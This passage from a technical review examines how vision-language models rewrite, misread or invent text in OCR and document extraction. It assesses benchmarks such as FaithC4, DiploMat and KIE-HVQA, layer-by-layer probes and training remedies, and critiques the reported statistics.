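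Lee and colleagues suspect that rewriting and the spread of errors to unaltered words have a common cause, because models that rewrite more also tend to make more errors on the surrounding text. The results for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B support this. Both had an error rate of 0.35% on clean pages, but on scrambled pages their error rates on unaltered words were 0.41% and 2.18%, respectively. Tesseract's results fit less well, because it never restored a scrambled word, yet its error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.40% to 1.09% on look-alike pages. Some of the spread may be an artefact of scoring, since software that lines up the output with the reference can assign one word's error to its neighbour.

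### Other languages

Chinese does not put spaces between words, so Lee and colleagues altered blocks of four characters, left out scrambling and scored the output by character. Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on altered pages than on clean ones, while Gemma4-E2B's error rate rose by up to 8.63 points. The Gemma figure covers only the 255 of 500 pages that the model processed successfully in every version.

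For most models, the alterations raised error more in Korean than in English. GPT-5.4-mini's average rise across the three kinds of alteration was 4.18 points in Korean and 1.50 in English, and Gemini-3-Flash's was 1.61 in Korean and 0.12 in English. InternVL3.5-4B was an exception on scrambled pages, where its rise was 3.74 points in Korean and 6.90 in English.

The Chinese results do not support Lee and colleagues' claim that their three-tier order holds in all three languages. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B was more robust than Tesseract, and the document model LightOnOCR-2-1B lost several times as much accuracy as the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B. Tesseract is the only traditional program in the Chinese and Korean tests. Its WER rose by only 0.16 points on scrambled Korean pages but was already 40.10% on clean ones, so it would still be a poor choice for Korean documents.

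Evidence from other scripts favours traditional OCR more clearly. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five open-weight VLMs with two traditional recognisers on rendered Ancient Greek and Arabic text. When characters were altered most heavily, the VLMs' median increases in character error rate ranged from 12.6 to 42.5 points in Greek and from 10.6 to 26.2 in Arabic. The traditional recognisers' median increases were at most 6.1 points in either language. When the researchers reordered the words but left each one intact, no VLM's median rose by more than 1.7 points, so unfamiliar strings of letters raised error rates far more than unfamiliar sentences did. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the VLMs may be reading unfamiliar strings badly rather than changing them into likelier ones.

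A model can also be biased toward the wrong language. In the Uruguayan archive, Gardella and colleagues noticed that Surya, a document VLM, corrected Spanish spelling less than the other VLMs, but often output an English word instead of a Spanish one when the print was ambiguous. They suggest that a stronger bias toward English could explain both patterns.

### The same models on different tests

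Before FaithC4, Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 1,706 longer documents: 891 research papers and 815 documents from GitHub, a site for software projects. They altered words of four or more letters in the same three ways, skipping very common words. They then prompted seven models to convert each page to Markdown, a simple text format, without adding any text that was not in the document.

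The main score was F1, which combines word-level precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The table gives the change in F1, in percentage points, on the research papers.

| System | Type | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | −11.38 | −14.18 | −9.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General VLM | −6.48 | −12.44 | −1.91 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | Document VLM | −8.71 | −8.49 | −4.71 |
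| MinerU2.5 | Document VLM | −3.15 | −7.64 | −2.20 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Document VLM | −0.37 | −2.90 | +0.39 |
| GLM-OCR | Document VLM | +0.23 | −1.63 | +0.52 |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | +0.35 | −0.18 | −0.82 |

On the GitHub documents, the largest drop was 7.04 points, again for Qwen3-VL-4B on look-alikes. Part of the difference may be because only about 8% of the words in an average GitHub document were altered, compared with 12% in a research paper.

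F1 and WER are different scales, so a drop of 11 points here isn't necessarily worse than a rise of 3 points on FaithC4, but the order of the models can still be compared. In both studies, Tesseract was robust and Qwen3-VL-4B was sensitive. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 stayed close to Tesseract under scrambling in the earlier study, but did nearly as badly as Qwen3-VL-4B on FaithC4.

Only 7.87% of PaddleOCR-VL-1.5's errors on scrambled words in FaithC4 restored the original word, so rewriting is not the main reason for its poor result. 40% of the errors bore no relation to either the printed or the original word. The model also failed outright on more English pages than any other system, mostly by repeating itself. A label such as "document VLM" is therefore a weak guide to how faithfully a model will copy a given kind of page.

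Other teams' tests produce even larger differences. CHAOS-Bench contains pages from academic papers. Each page has two or three words with one wrong character each, according to *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026). *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), which introduced the test, reports that its model preserved an average of 14% of the altered words on a page, the best result among the models compared.

*Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the small general-purpose model Qwen3.5-2B on CHAOS-Bench and on GlitchText, a test with errors planted in familiar passages on a plain background. The model preserved 4% of the altered words on CHAOS-Bench. On GlitchText it identified 76% of the planted errors and corrected 15%. Misread and missing words also count against the model on CHAOS-Bench, so the 4% score does not mean it rewrote the other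 96%. Illegible print is not the main cause of the low score, because the same model got 60% of the altered words right after Wang and colleagues trained it to preserve odd text.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested the other extreme by replacing the text of 112 English pages with random strings of letters. The precision of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general-purpose VLM, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%, while that of PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, fell from 94.4% to 89.5%. Liang and colleagues conclude that VLMs depend heavily on knowing which text is likely. That seems right, but these pages have no original words for a model to restore, so the result measures how well a model reads without that help and is weak evidence of how often it rewrites text.

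These tests differ in how many words they alter, how severely they alter them, and what kind of page they use, so no single percentage describes how often VLMs rewrite legible text. All of the tests also use synthetic pages. Models do change legible text in real documents too. Besides the misspellings in the Uruguayan archive, *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) gives examples of models correcting students' mistakes in handwritten work. Neither study measures how often models change genuine spelling errors.

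### Wrong sums in handwriting

FaithC4 also has a gap that matters for invoices, because Lee and colleagues altered only words made up entirely of letters and left every amount, date and mixed code (such as R7K-41830-Q) unchanged. They tested product identifiers separately, but those were random strings, with no likelier version for a model to substitute. If a printed total disagrees with the items above it, the sum of those items is a likelier version.

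Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, tested this kind of conflict with handwritten equations. They assembled false equations from recorded pen strokes, so they knew exactly which digits the writer had made. Each false equation differs from a true one in a single digit, such as 37 × 9 = 533 instead of 37 × 9 = 333. If a model transcribes the false equation as the true one, they call the change a repair.

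A model that often mistakes 5 for 3 would produce some repairs by accident. To allow for this, the researchers replaced the arithmetic sign with a meaningless triangle and recorded how often each model confused one digit with another. This gives C[w, v], the probability of reading a written digit w as v. When a model misreads a false equation but keeps its sign and number of digits, the probability that ordinary confusion alone produced the true equation is

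q = Πᵢ C[wᵢ, tᵢ] / (1 − Πᵢ C[wᵢ, wᵢ]),

where wᵢ is the written digit in position i and tᵢ is the digit in the true equation. The numerator is the probability of reading exactly the true equation, and the denominator is the probability of misreading at least one digit. Adding up q over all such misreadings gives the expected number of accidental repairs.

The models read 300 false equations three times each. Qwen3.5-4B made 72 repairs (8.0% of its readings), while ordinary confusion predicted 3.7. Nine of the ten open models met a preset criterion of strong evidence for at least twice as many repairs as expected. The effect also appears in commercial models from late 2026. GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs against an expected 4.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 against 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 against 2.9, which was too few to establish whether it shows the effect.

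The criterion was harder to meet on less tidy images. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama made the equations look like poor scans, seven of the ten open models met it, one fewer than they had required for a positive result. On photographs of handwritten solutions, models replaced a wrong value with the correct one in 7 to 32% of readings, but the check for accidental repairs was badly calibrated on those photographs, so this range is only rough.

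FaithC4 and *DiploMat* mostly measure transcription, whereas an extractive question asks for one value. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found that all ten open models, when asked for the whole equation, repaired digits that they read correctly when asked for each one alone. Asking for less does not always help, though. When Lee and colleagues highlighted one scrambled word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it, 31% of the answers were wrong and 4.9% were the original word, both higher than in full-page transcription. In both tests the researchers showed the model where to look, while a model asked for an invoice total has to find it first.

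## Why does the model's expectation override what is on the page?

The usual explanation for rewriting is that the language prior outweighs the evidence from the image. Suppose a model is copying the name Halcyonn Paynts from the fictional invoice. It has produced "Halcyonn Pa" and can continue with "ynts", which is on the page, or with "ints". Language alone favours "ints" by 200 to 1, because "Paints" is common in company names and "Paynts" is not. The image favours "ynts" by 50 to 1, because the next letter has a tail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with a prior expectation, gives

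p(s | image) ∝ p(image | s) × p(s),

where s is a candidate string, p(s) is its probability before taking the image into account, and p(image | s) is how well the image fits it. The odds multiply to 50/200, or 1 to 4, so the printed spelling gets a probability of 20%. Software that always picks the most likely continuation returns "Paints".

| On the page | Alternative | Odds from language | Odds from the image | Probability of the printed string |
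|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paynts | Paints | 1 to 200 | 50 to 1 | 20% |
| Paynts, in sharper type | Paints | 1 to 200 | 2,000 to 1 | 91% |
| R7K-41830-Q | R7K-47830-Q | 1 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 98% |

The figures are made up, and a VLM does not calculate the two factors separately, but the formula still gives testable predictions. The model should rewrite a string only where a more familiar one is available, so visual evidence too weak for "Paynts" can be strong enough for the invoice number. Clearer visual evidence should also overcome a strong prior. If a stain hides the letter, the image does not distinguish between the two strings, and the output depends on the prior alone. *Seeing is Believing?*, a study of blurred and obscured documents, attributes invented text partly to this overreliance on language.

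The formula also shows why the cause is hard to establish. The model could output "Paints" because the prior is too strong, or because the vision encoder blurred the difference between y and i before passing its output to the language model. Different training or decoding might weaken an overly strong prior, but only a better encoder or a higher resolution can supply missing detail.

### A layer-by-layer probe of Qwen3-VL-4B

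Lee and colleagues looked for where rewriting arises inside Qwen3-VL-4B. Its language model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, and each layer updates the vectors that represent the visual and text tokens. They picked one word at random from each of 500 English pages, highlighted it in yellow, and asked the model to reply with only that word. They repeated this with the word's letters scrambled, swapped for look-alikes, or replaced with random ones.

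For each altered page, they used cosine similarity to compare the model's internal state with its state on the unaltered page. The state was the output of each layer's feed-forward network (which processes each token's vector separately) at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They also recorded how much attention the model gave to the highlighted word's part of the image when it produced the first token of its answer. In the table, an attention ratio of 2 means that the scrambled word received twice as much attention as the original.

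| Layer | Similarity, scrambled | Similarity, look-alike | Similarity, random | Attention ratio, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 2.14 |
| 12 | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 1.14 |
| 28 | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 1.56 |
| 32 | 0.882 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 1.93 |
| 35 | 0.602 | 0.469 | 0.321 | 1.39 |

The internal states are almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverge, most of all for random letters. The similarity of 0.602 for scrambled words is probably too high. The breakdown by word length covers only 409 scrambled words, with an average similarity of about 0.52, so the higher figure may include 91 words that scrambling left unchanged.

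The model attended more to scrambled words than to the originals at eight of the ten layers measured. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration, and that something other than attention determines whether it rewrites the word. But the attention figures are averages over all the scrambled words, 69% of which the model copied correctly, so they are weak evidence about the 20 words it restored to their original spelling.

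To study those 20, the researchers divided the scrambled words into four equal groups by their similarity at layer 35.

| Group | Average similarity | Words restored | Share of all scrambled words | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar | 0.341 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 0.454 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Third | 0.548 | 1 | 0.24% | about 1% |
| Most similar | 0.730 | 19 | 4.66% | about 19% |

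Lee and colleagues report a rewriting rate of 4.66% in the most similar group, but they divided that group's 19 rewritten words by all 409 words. The group has only about 102 words, so its rate is about 19%, and the link between similarity and rewriting is stronger than they report. Even so, the model did not rewrite about four out of five words in that group, which contradicts their statement that rewriting happens "precisely when the representation barely moves".

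It is also unclear whether high similarity at layer 35 leads the model to answer with the original word or only reflects that the model has already chosen it. Layer 35 is the last layer, and its output at the end of the prompt feeds directly into the choice of the first answer token. The model almost always answers with the original word on unaltered pages, so if it is about to give the same answer on a scrambled page, its final state should be similar for that reason alone.

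Settling this would require changing the model's internal state and checking whether its answer changes. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues did this in VLMs, using images that contradict common sense. They found a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mediate the conflict between the image and the model's stored knowledge, and they could steer the model toward that knowledge by intervening in those heads. This is causal evidence that image and expectation compete, but it does not come from documents.

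Word length also mattered in the FaithC4 probe. Qwen3-VL-4B restored 18 of 208 scrambled words with four to six letters, 2 of 63 with seven, and none of 138 with eight or more. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cut-off between seven and eight letters. The results clearly differ between short and long words, but they don't establish where the cut-off is. If the true rate for words of eight or nine letters were the same as for seven-letter words, there would still be about a 6% chance that the model restored none of the 86 tested.

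The researchers suggest that scrambling disrupts a long word too much for the model to recover it from its prior, so the model relies on the image instead. Even so, it copied only 62% of words with ten or more letters exactly, compared with 73% of four-letter words. Its mistakes on the long words were mostly near misses, which a reader is more likely to notice.

In about 4% of cases, the model's answer was unrelated to either the altered or the original word. Most of these answers were prominent words from elsewhere on the page, which makes them equivalent to wrong-field answers. For example, when asked for a highlighted word that had originally been "health", the model answered "keto", the topic of the page. Lee and colleagues call this context leakage. They think it has the same cause as rewriting but occurs when the alteration has left the word too disrupted to recover.

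Their figures do not support that explanation. The model also gave unrelated answers on 2.8% of unaltered pages, so altering the word added only about one percentage point. Random letters disrupted the representation far more than scrambling did, yet produced unrelated answers at almost the same rate (4.0% against 3.9%). None of the 52 longest scrambled words produced an unrelated answer, even though their average similarity was the lowest. A simpler explanation is that the model sometimes fails to locate the highlighted word.

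### A stronger language teacher and worse copying

The probe recorded what happened inside a model without changing it. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) changed a model's language side and measured the effect on copying, although their main aim was to restore the language ability that a model loses when developers train it on images.

Their method uses distillation, which trains a "student" model to match the output probabilities of a "teacher". The student was nanoVLM, a small VLM with 460 million parameters. The teacher was the text-only language model from which developers had built nanoVLM. Since the teacher could not process images, it used the student's stored attention vectors, which carry information from the image as well as the text. For each token, training minimised

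L = α × L_soft + (1 − α) × L_hard,

where L_soft is the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and L_hard is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The researchers set α to 0.7 for eight language-heavy datasets and to 0 for nine datasets of documents, charts and other images with text. The teacher therefore never directly guided the student's answers on documents. A control model had the same data and number of training steps, but no teacher.

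Distillation raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of completing short passages, from 0.326 to 0.394. It lowered the score on OCRBench, a 1,000-question test of reading text in images, from 726 to 600.

| OCRBench questions | Number | Control | Distilled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | 150 | 137 | 133 | −4 |
| Handwriting, digits, nonsense strings and handwritten maths | 250 | 176 | 153 | −23 |
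| Questions about text in photographs | 200 | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Questions about documents | 200 | 116 | 90 | −26 |
| Key information extraction | 200 | 147 | 84 | −63 |

Accuracy in key information extraction dropped from 73.5% to 42%, while text recognition hardly changed. The score on DocVQA, which usually gives partial credit for altered answers, fell only from 0.767 to 0.740. Irawan and colleagues conclude that a stronger language prior improves a model's understanding of text but makes it worse at copying text exactly and at picking the right field.

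Three patterns appeared in 172 examples that the control model got right and the distilled model got wrong. In some, the distilled model turned a nonsense string into a word, such as "PEAEC" into "peace". In others, it returned a value from the wrong field, such as 13.40 from another row instead of a total of 14.20, or a shop's opening hours instead of the date. It also paraphrased, shortening "21–49 years of age" to "21–49 years" and 5.04 to 5.

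The researchers do not report how many of the 172 fit each pattern, and some of their examples fit badly. They list "beer" read as "6er" and "both" read as "6.4" under rewriting, but these answers are less like ordinary words than the originals, so they are misreadings. They also list "program staff" becoming "nutrition health director" as a paraphrase, but it is a different answer.

The experiment is stronger evidence than the probe because the control isolates the effect of distillation. Although it uses only one small model, with one training run per version, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. All five distilled versions scored between 452 and 601 on OCRBench, while the two versions given the same amount of extra training without a teacher scored 722 and 726. The lowest score came from the version in which the teacher also guided answers about documents.

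It is less certain that the stronger prior itself caused the losses. Distillation also trained the student to produce internal vectors that a text-only model could use, which may have reduced the visual detail in them. Cutting α from 0.7 to 0.3 barely changed either the HellaSwag score or the OCRBench total, so it did not show whether a weaker prior would do less harm.

The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models either. The student's vision encoder takes images of 512 by 512 pixels, and the model represents each image with 64 visual tokens, so each token covers four times as many pixels as one in Qwen3-VL. Because the visual evidence for small print is this coarse, even a modest change in the prior could alter many answers.

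### Answers that conflict with the model's own reading

If a model can read a string correctly when shown where it is, but answers a question with a different string, lost visual detail does not fully explain the mismatch. Shao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Is Cognition Consistent with Perception?*, tested for such conflicts by asking about the same text twice. They took extractive questions from five datasets of documents, forms and charts and recorded the model's answers. Then they drew a red box around the text containing the correct answer and asked the model what the box contained. They counted the two responses as consistent if the text the model read from the box included its earlier answer.

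In a study that Shao and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, 12% to 25% of pairs conflicted across the five models tested. GPT-4o was consistent in 75.26% of pairs. In one case, it read "Doral" in the box but answered "Doraf". Newer models may do better.

The conflict rate differs from the error rate because a harmless extra word in an answer counts as a conflict, while the same mistake made twice counts as consistent. The rate also depends heavily on the documents. After fine-tuning on the datasets' training questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was consistent in 93.8% of pairs from DocVQA but only 75.2% of pairs from DeepForm, a dataset for extracting fields from forms.

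The researchers then inspected a random tenth of the conflicts from InternVL2-2B, a smaller open model. In 41.3%, the model got characters wrong in one of its two responses. In another 17.4%, it read the boxed text correctly but gave an answer that the researchers considered more plausible as language. In 34.8%, it read the box correctly but hallucinated an answer, which they attributed to limited understanding.

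The last two groups together make up about half of the sample. In those cases the model could read the text but did not return it. The sample may be small, since the percentages would fit as few as 46 conflicts. Without the red box, the model also has to locate the text, so it may have failed in some of these cases because it did not find it.

The examples of "more plausible" answers are also unconvincing. In one, the model read "round tin packaging" correctly but answered "round in packaging". In another, it read "sustainable development" but answered "sustainability development". Both answers are less natural than the printed text. They show that the model changed text it had read correctly, but not that it did so in favor of more familiar wording.

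Shao and colleagues propose a different cause: the training data. Developers often use labels from OCR software to train models to read text, and labels written by people or other language models to train them to answer questions. The two sets of labels contain different mistakes and conventions, so a model can learn to treat the same text differently in the two tasks.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned three models on examples that connect the tasks. Some examples used special markers to identify answers taken from the page. Others gave a proposed answer and trained the model to read the boxed text before confirming or correcting that answer. Average consistency rose from 76.4% to 80.1% for InternVL2-2B, from 79.2% to 82.8% for InternVL2-8B, and from 85.0% to 88.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on DocVQA questions rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points. The gains suggest that mismatched training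 contributes to the problem, but most of the conflicts remained.

### Misspelled signs and attention to the text

In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied how models rewrite what they read in photographs of signs, packaging and other scene text. When the researchers edited a "MOTEL" sign to read "MMOTEL", models still answered "MOTEL". The researchers call this error semantic hallucination.

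For each wrong answer, they found the first token that differed from the correct one. They then took the internal state at each layer of the language model, passed it through the component that normally produces the final probabilities, and calculated

S = P(wrong token) / (P(wrong token) + P(correct token)).

A high S means the layer favours the wrong token. Layers that gave a larger share of their attention within the image to the area containing the text tended to have a lower S. The rank correlation, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, ranged from −0.68 to −0.80 for two models on three datasets.

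Liu and colleagues suggest that accurate attention reduces hallucination. Their correlation cannot establish this, because it compares layers at different depths, and depth could affect both attention accuracy and hallucination. Early layers also do not normally feed directly into the output component, so the probabilities calculated from them may mean little.

Their remedy provides a better test. It needs no training. The software uses the model's own attention to estimate where the text is, then selects the layer that attends to that area most. It adds a little of that layer's state to the final one before the model chooses a token:

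H_new = 0.9 × H_final + 0.1 × H_selected.

The researchers tested the remedy on TextHalu-Bench, their set of 1,730 samples with many nonsense strings, isolated numbers and incomplete words. The remedy raised the F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 48.3 to 53.8 and that of Mini-Monkey, another small VLM, from 46.5 to 50.6, but LLaVA-NeXT gained only 0.6 points. It also increased Qwen2.5-VL's total processing time by about a third. Fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 images with edited lettering was less effective, adding about one point for each of the two models the researchers tried it on.

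These gains suggest that some layers retain information about the printed letters that the final layer underuses. They provide weaker evidence that attention is the reason, because mixing in other intermediate layers also reduced hallucinations, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary text. Most of the errors remain even with the remedy, whereas people scored 96.8 on the same test. Some of the remaining errors probably don't come from the model rewriting what is printed, since the images include hidden and low-contrast text.

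### Does the vision encoder lose the detail first?

A model can read unaltered pages accurately even if its encoder loses visual detail, because familiar words can be recognized from less visual evidence. The encoder might pass on enough detail to identify "standard" but too little to transcribe the scrambled "sdanartd".

Random strings are a better check, since the language prior cannot supply their letters. In the highlighted-word test by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B copied 76% of random strings exactly, compared with 69% of scrambled words. The encoder had therefore passed on enough detail to spell most of the unfamiliar strings. The language-prior account predicts the lower score on scrambled words, because each one has a familiar alternative. The comparison is imperfect because the random set appears to include some shorter words that the scrambled set leaves out.

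The training experiments also suggest that lost detail is not the only cause. Irawan and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed, so changes in the encoder cannot explain why the distilled model copied worse than the control. However, they did train the component that projects visual features into the language model, and detail could have been lost there. Shao and colleagues made a model's answers more consistent with its reading by training only the language model. The handwritten equations in *DiploMat* are further evidence of another cause, because models "repaired" digits that they could read correctly one at a time.

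The model's expectation does not explain every error. On random strings, 17% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers were wrong but within two edits of the printed text. These strings contained no familiar word for the model to restore, so it had either received too little detail or failed to spell out what it received.

*TongGuOCR* (2026), a system for historical Chinese documents, addresses both of these problems. It first crops the page into blocks of neighbouring lines to keep the characters clearly visible. It also expands the language model's vocabulary to represent rare characters better, and trains the model to follow the text from one line to the next. It scored 97.93 and 93.76 for accuracy on two benchmarks, ahead of the traditional OCR programs and VLMs in the comparison. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that both the cropping and the changes to the recogniser helped. This supports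 the view that visibility and vocabulary limit accuracy on unusual characters, but the scores do not separate rewriting from other mistakes.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to identify what caused individual errors in text extracted from scans of printed Ancient Greek. They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each token with and without the image, and called the difference image gain. A wrong word that is almost as probable without the image likely comes from the language prior, while one that depends on the image is probably a misreading.

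A familiar word in place of an odd one does not prove that the language prior overrode the image. The language-prior account predicts that fluent wrong words will have a lower image gain than ordinary confusions between similar letters. For olmOCR-2-7B, their gain was lower by 0.31 on average within a page, but for Qwen3-VL-8B it was higher by 0.68. The difference for Qwen3-VL-2B was small and not statistically significant. In Arabic, fluent wrong words had a lower median image gain in all three models.

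## What do models do when the value is illegible or absent?

Most of the tests so far used text that a model could have copied. Real files also contain stained receipts, faded carbon copies and empty boxes. For these, the right answer depends on how much of the value is legible. The table shows three cases on the Halcyonn Paynts invoice.

| Case | On the page | Faithful answer | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
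| Partly legible | An invoice number with one digit under a stain | R7K-4?830-Q, with the hidden digit marked | R7K-47830-Q |
| Wholly illegible | A stain over the whole total | "Illegible" | 1,310.00 |
| Never present | An empty purchase-order box | Null | PO-20419 |

A clerk who sees "illegible" in a field can rescan the page or call the supplier, while null means there is nothing to look for. If the schema allows only null, the clerk can't tell the two cases apart.

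A model can sometimes calculate a hidden value from the rest of the page. If a stain covers an invoice's total but the subtotal and tax are readable, the model can add 1,070.42 and 214.08 to get 1,284.50. The document supports this figure, so it isn't invented, but the printed total may be different if a clerk added wrongly. A faithful answer therefore labels the figure as calculated. If the stain also hides a digit of the invoice number, nothing on the page supports a guess at that digit, so the guess is an invention even in the one case in ten when it is right.

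### Marking doubtful characters

*Seeing is Believing?*, by researchers at ByteDance, introduced the benchmark KIE-HVQA in 2025 to test how models read partly legible values, one character at a time. The benchmark has 400 test items and 2,000 training samples. The test items come from OCRBench extraction questions, photographed receipts in the WildReceipt dataset, and identity cards and other documents that the researchers made with fictional details, using GPT-4o's image generator and Photoshop.

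For the OCRBench items, software located each character of the answer and damaged some at random. The researchers then cropped each damaged character from the image and asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B whether it was visible. A person checked the label only when the two models disagreed. The benchmark also reports results for both models.

Each character gets one of three labels. Clear characters must appear in the answer unchanged. Partly hidden characters that a person could still recognise must also appear, with a mark to show the damage. Unrecognisable characters must be replaced with a space. In the researchers' example, the word "Beautiful" has six clear letters (B, a, u, f, u, l), a partly hidden "e", and an unrecognisable "t" and "i", so the correct final answer is "Beau ful".

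The benchmark uses the ANLS formula, without the cut-off, to score three strings: the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final answer. If a model ignores the marking scheme and answers "Beautiful", the scoring software may treat the unmarked letters as clear.

| String | Reference | Model's answer | Edits / longer length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear characters | Bauful | Beautiful | 3/9 | 0.67 |
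| Unclear characters | e | (none) | 1/1 | 0 |
| Final answer | Beau ful | Beautiful | 2/9 | 0.78 |

The model has supplied two letters that nobody could see, yet it gets 0.78 for the final answer and 0.48 on average.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use the marks in two stages. First, they fine-tuned it on images of damaged words, paired with written-out reasoning that GPT-4o and the text model DeepSeek-R1 had produced. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a group of answers to each question and a formula gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to

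Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The reward combines the three similarity scores and shrinks when the answer has the wrong number of clear, partly hidden or unrecognisable characters. Answering "Beautiful" without marks would lower the reward twice, through lower similarity scores and through wrong counts (9, 0 and 0 instead of 6, 1 and 2).

| Model | Clear | Unclear | Final answer | Average |
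|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model, both stages | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |
| Trained 7B model, first stage only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.64 | 32.81 | 16.95 | 22.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 20.02 | 24.19 | 20.37 | 21.53 |
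| InternVL3-78B | 6.09 | 8.59 | 6.43 | 7.04 |

The researchers emphasise the lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o. The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the untrained models, was 23 points. These results are from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the commercial ones.

When the researchers rewarded the model only for clear characters, its score on unclear ones fell to 44.15, from 57.25 before reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model only for what it reads correctly may therefore make it worse at handling what it can't read.

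### Are the low scores about reading or about format?

A score of 23% on clear characters is surprisingly low for GPT-4o, and poor text recognition can't explain it. The same paper reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 163 of 200 ordinary extraction questions on OCRBench, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 182 before training and 183 after.

The required format probably explains part of the low scores. InternVL3-78B scored about 2% on all three measures for the OCRBench items, although even a plain "Beautiful" would earn about half marks in the example above. An answer about a completely hidden value could fairly score near zero, but hidden values are unlikely to explain the low scores on almost every item. The researchers describe the prompt for the untrained Qwen model only as "zero-shot" (without worked examples), so it is hard to tell how well the untrained models knew the marking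 scheme.

GPT-4o also scored higher on unclear characters than on clear ones, which would be odd if the scores measured reading ability. The scoring formula gives full marks when the reference and the answer are both empty, so a model that never labels a character unclear would get full marks for unclear characters on any item that has none.

The format can penalise a useful answer, as one of the paper's illustrations shows. GPT-4o correctly gave the sodium content on a nutrition label as 224 mg, although one digit was partly covered. The researchers counted this as a failure because GPT-4o had not marked the second digit as damaged. In the companion example, a Qwen model did invent a digit, reading a carbohydrate value as 54.1 g when its second digit was unrecognisable.

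Unlike the others, the trained model had also practised the marking scheme, and its reinforcement learning used part of WildReceipt, the source of the test receipts. Judging by the published averages, receipts make up about 60% of the test set, so they dominate the results. KIE-HVQA is good evidence that a small model can learn to mark doubtful characters, but it can't establish how often GPT-4o invents characters.

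It also cannot show whether larger models do better. The results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models, which the researchers label 8B and 72B, are identical in all 16 columns. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-78B have the same four scores on identity cards. Independent runs would be unlikely to match to two decimal places, so some rows probably contain copying errors.

### Newer models on damaged images

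*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) provides a better comparison of model sizes. The researchers tested 18 systems on 812 images with and without damage. Of these images, 482 show documents, receipts, handwriting and other text, and the rest show charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The researchers applied two kinds of blur, warping, shifted colour channels and a snow-like overlay, each at three levels of severity.

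A system's retention is its accuracy on damaged images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The table gives the average retention over the 15 conditions and the retention in the worst single condition for the text images. The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention.

| System | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
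| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7% | 98.6% | 92.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 96.1% | 87.5% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 72.8% | 95.4% | 82.6% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9% | 93.3% | 79.4% | 50% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8% | 93.9% | 83.8% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 54.2% | 90.3% | 77.0% | 42% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 90.2% | 75.3% | 40% |

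Most systems lost less than a tenth of their accuracy on average, but GPT-5.2 lost a fifth in the worst condition. Accuracy fell more on charts, tables and diagrams, where worst-case retention averaged 67.6%, compared with 82.6% for the text images.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not always more robust, because InternVL3.5-14B kept a larger share of its accuracy than the 38B version. That holds for the share retained, but a user would still get more correct answers from the 38B model, even in its worst condition.

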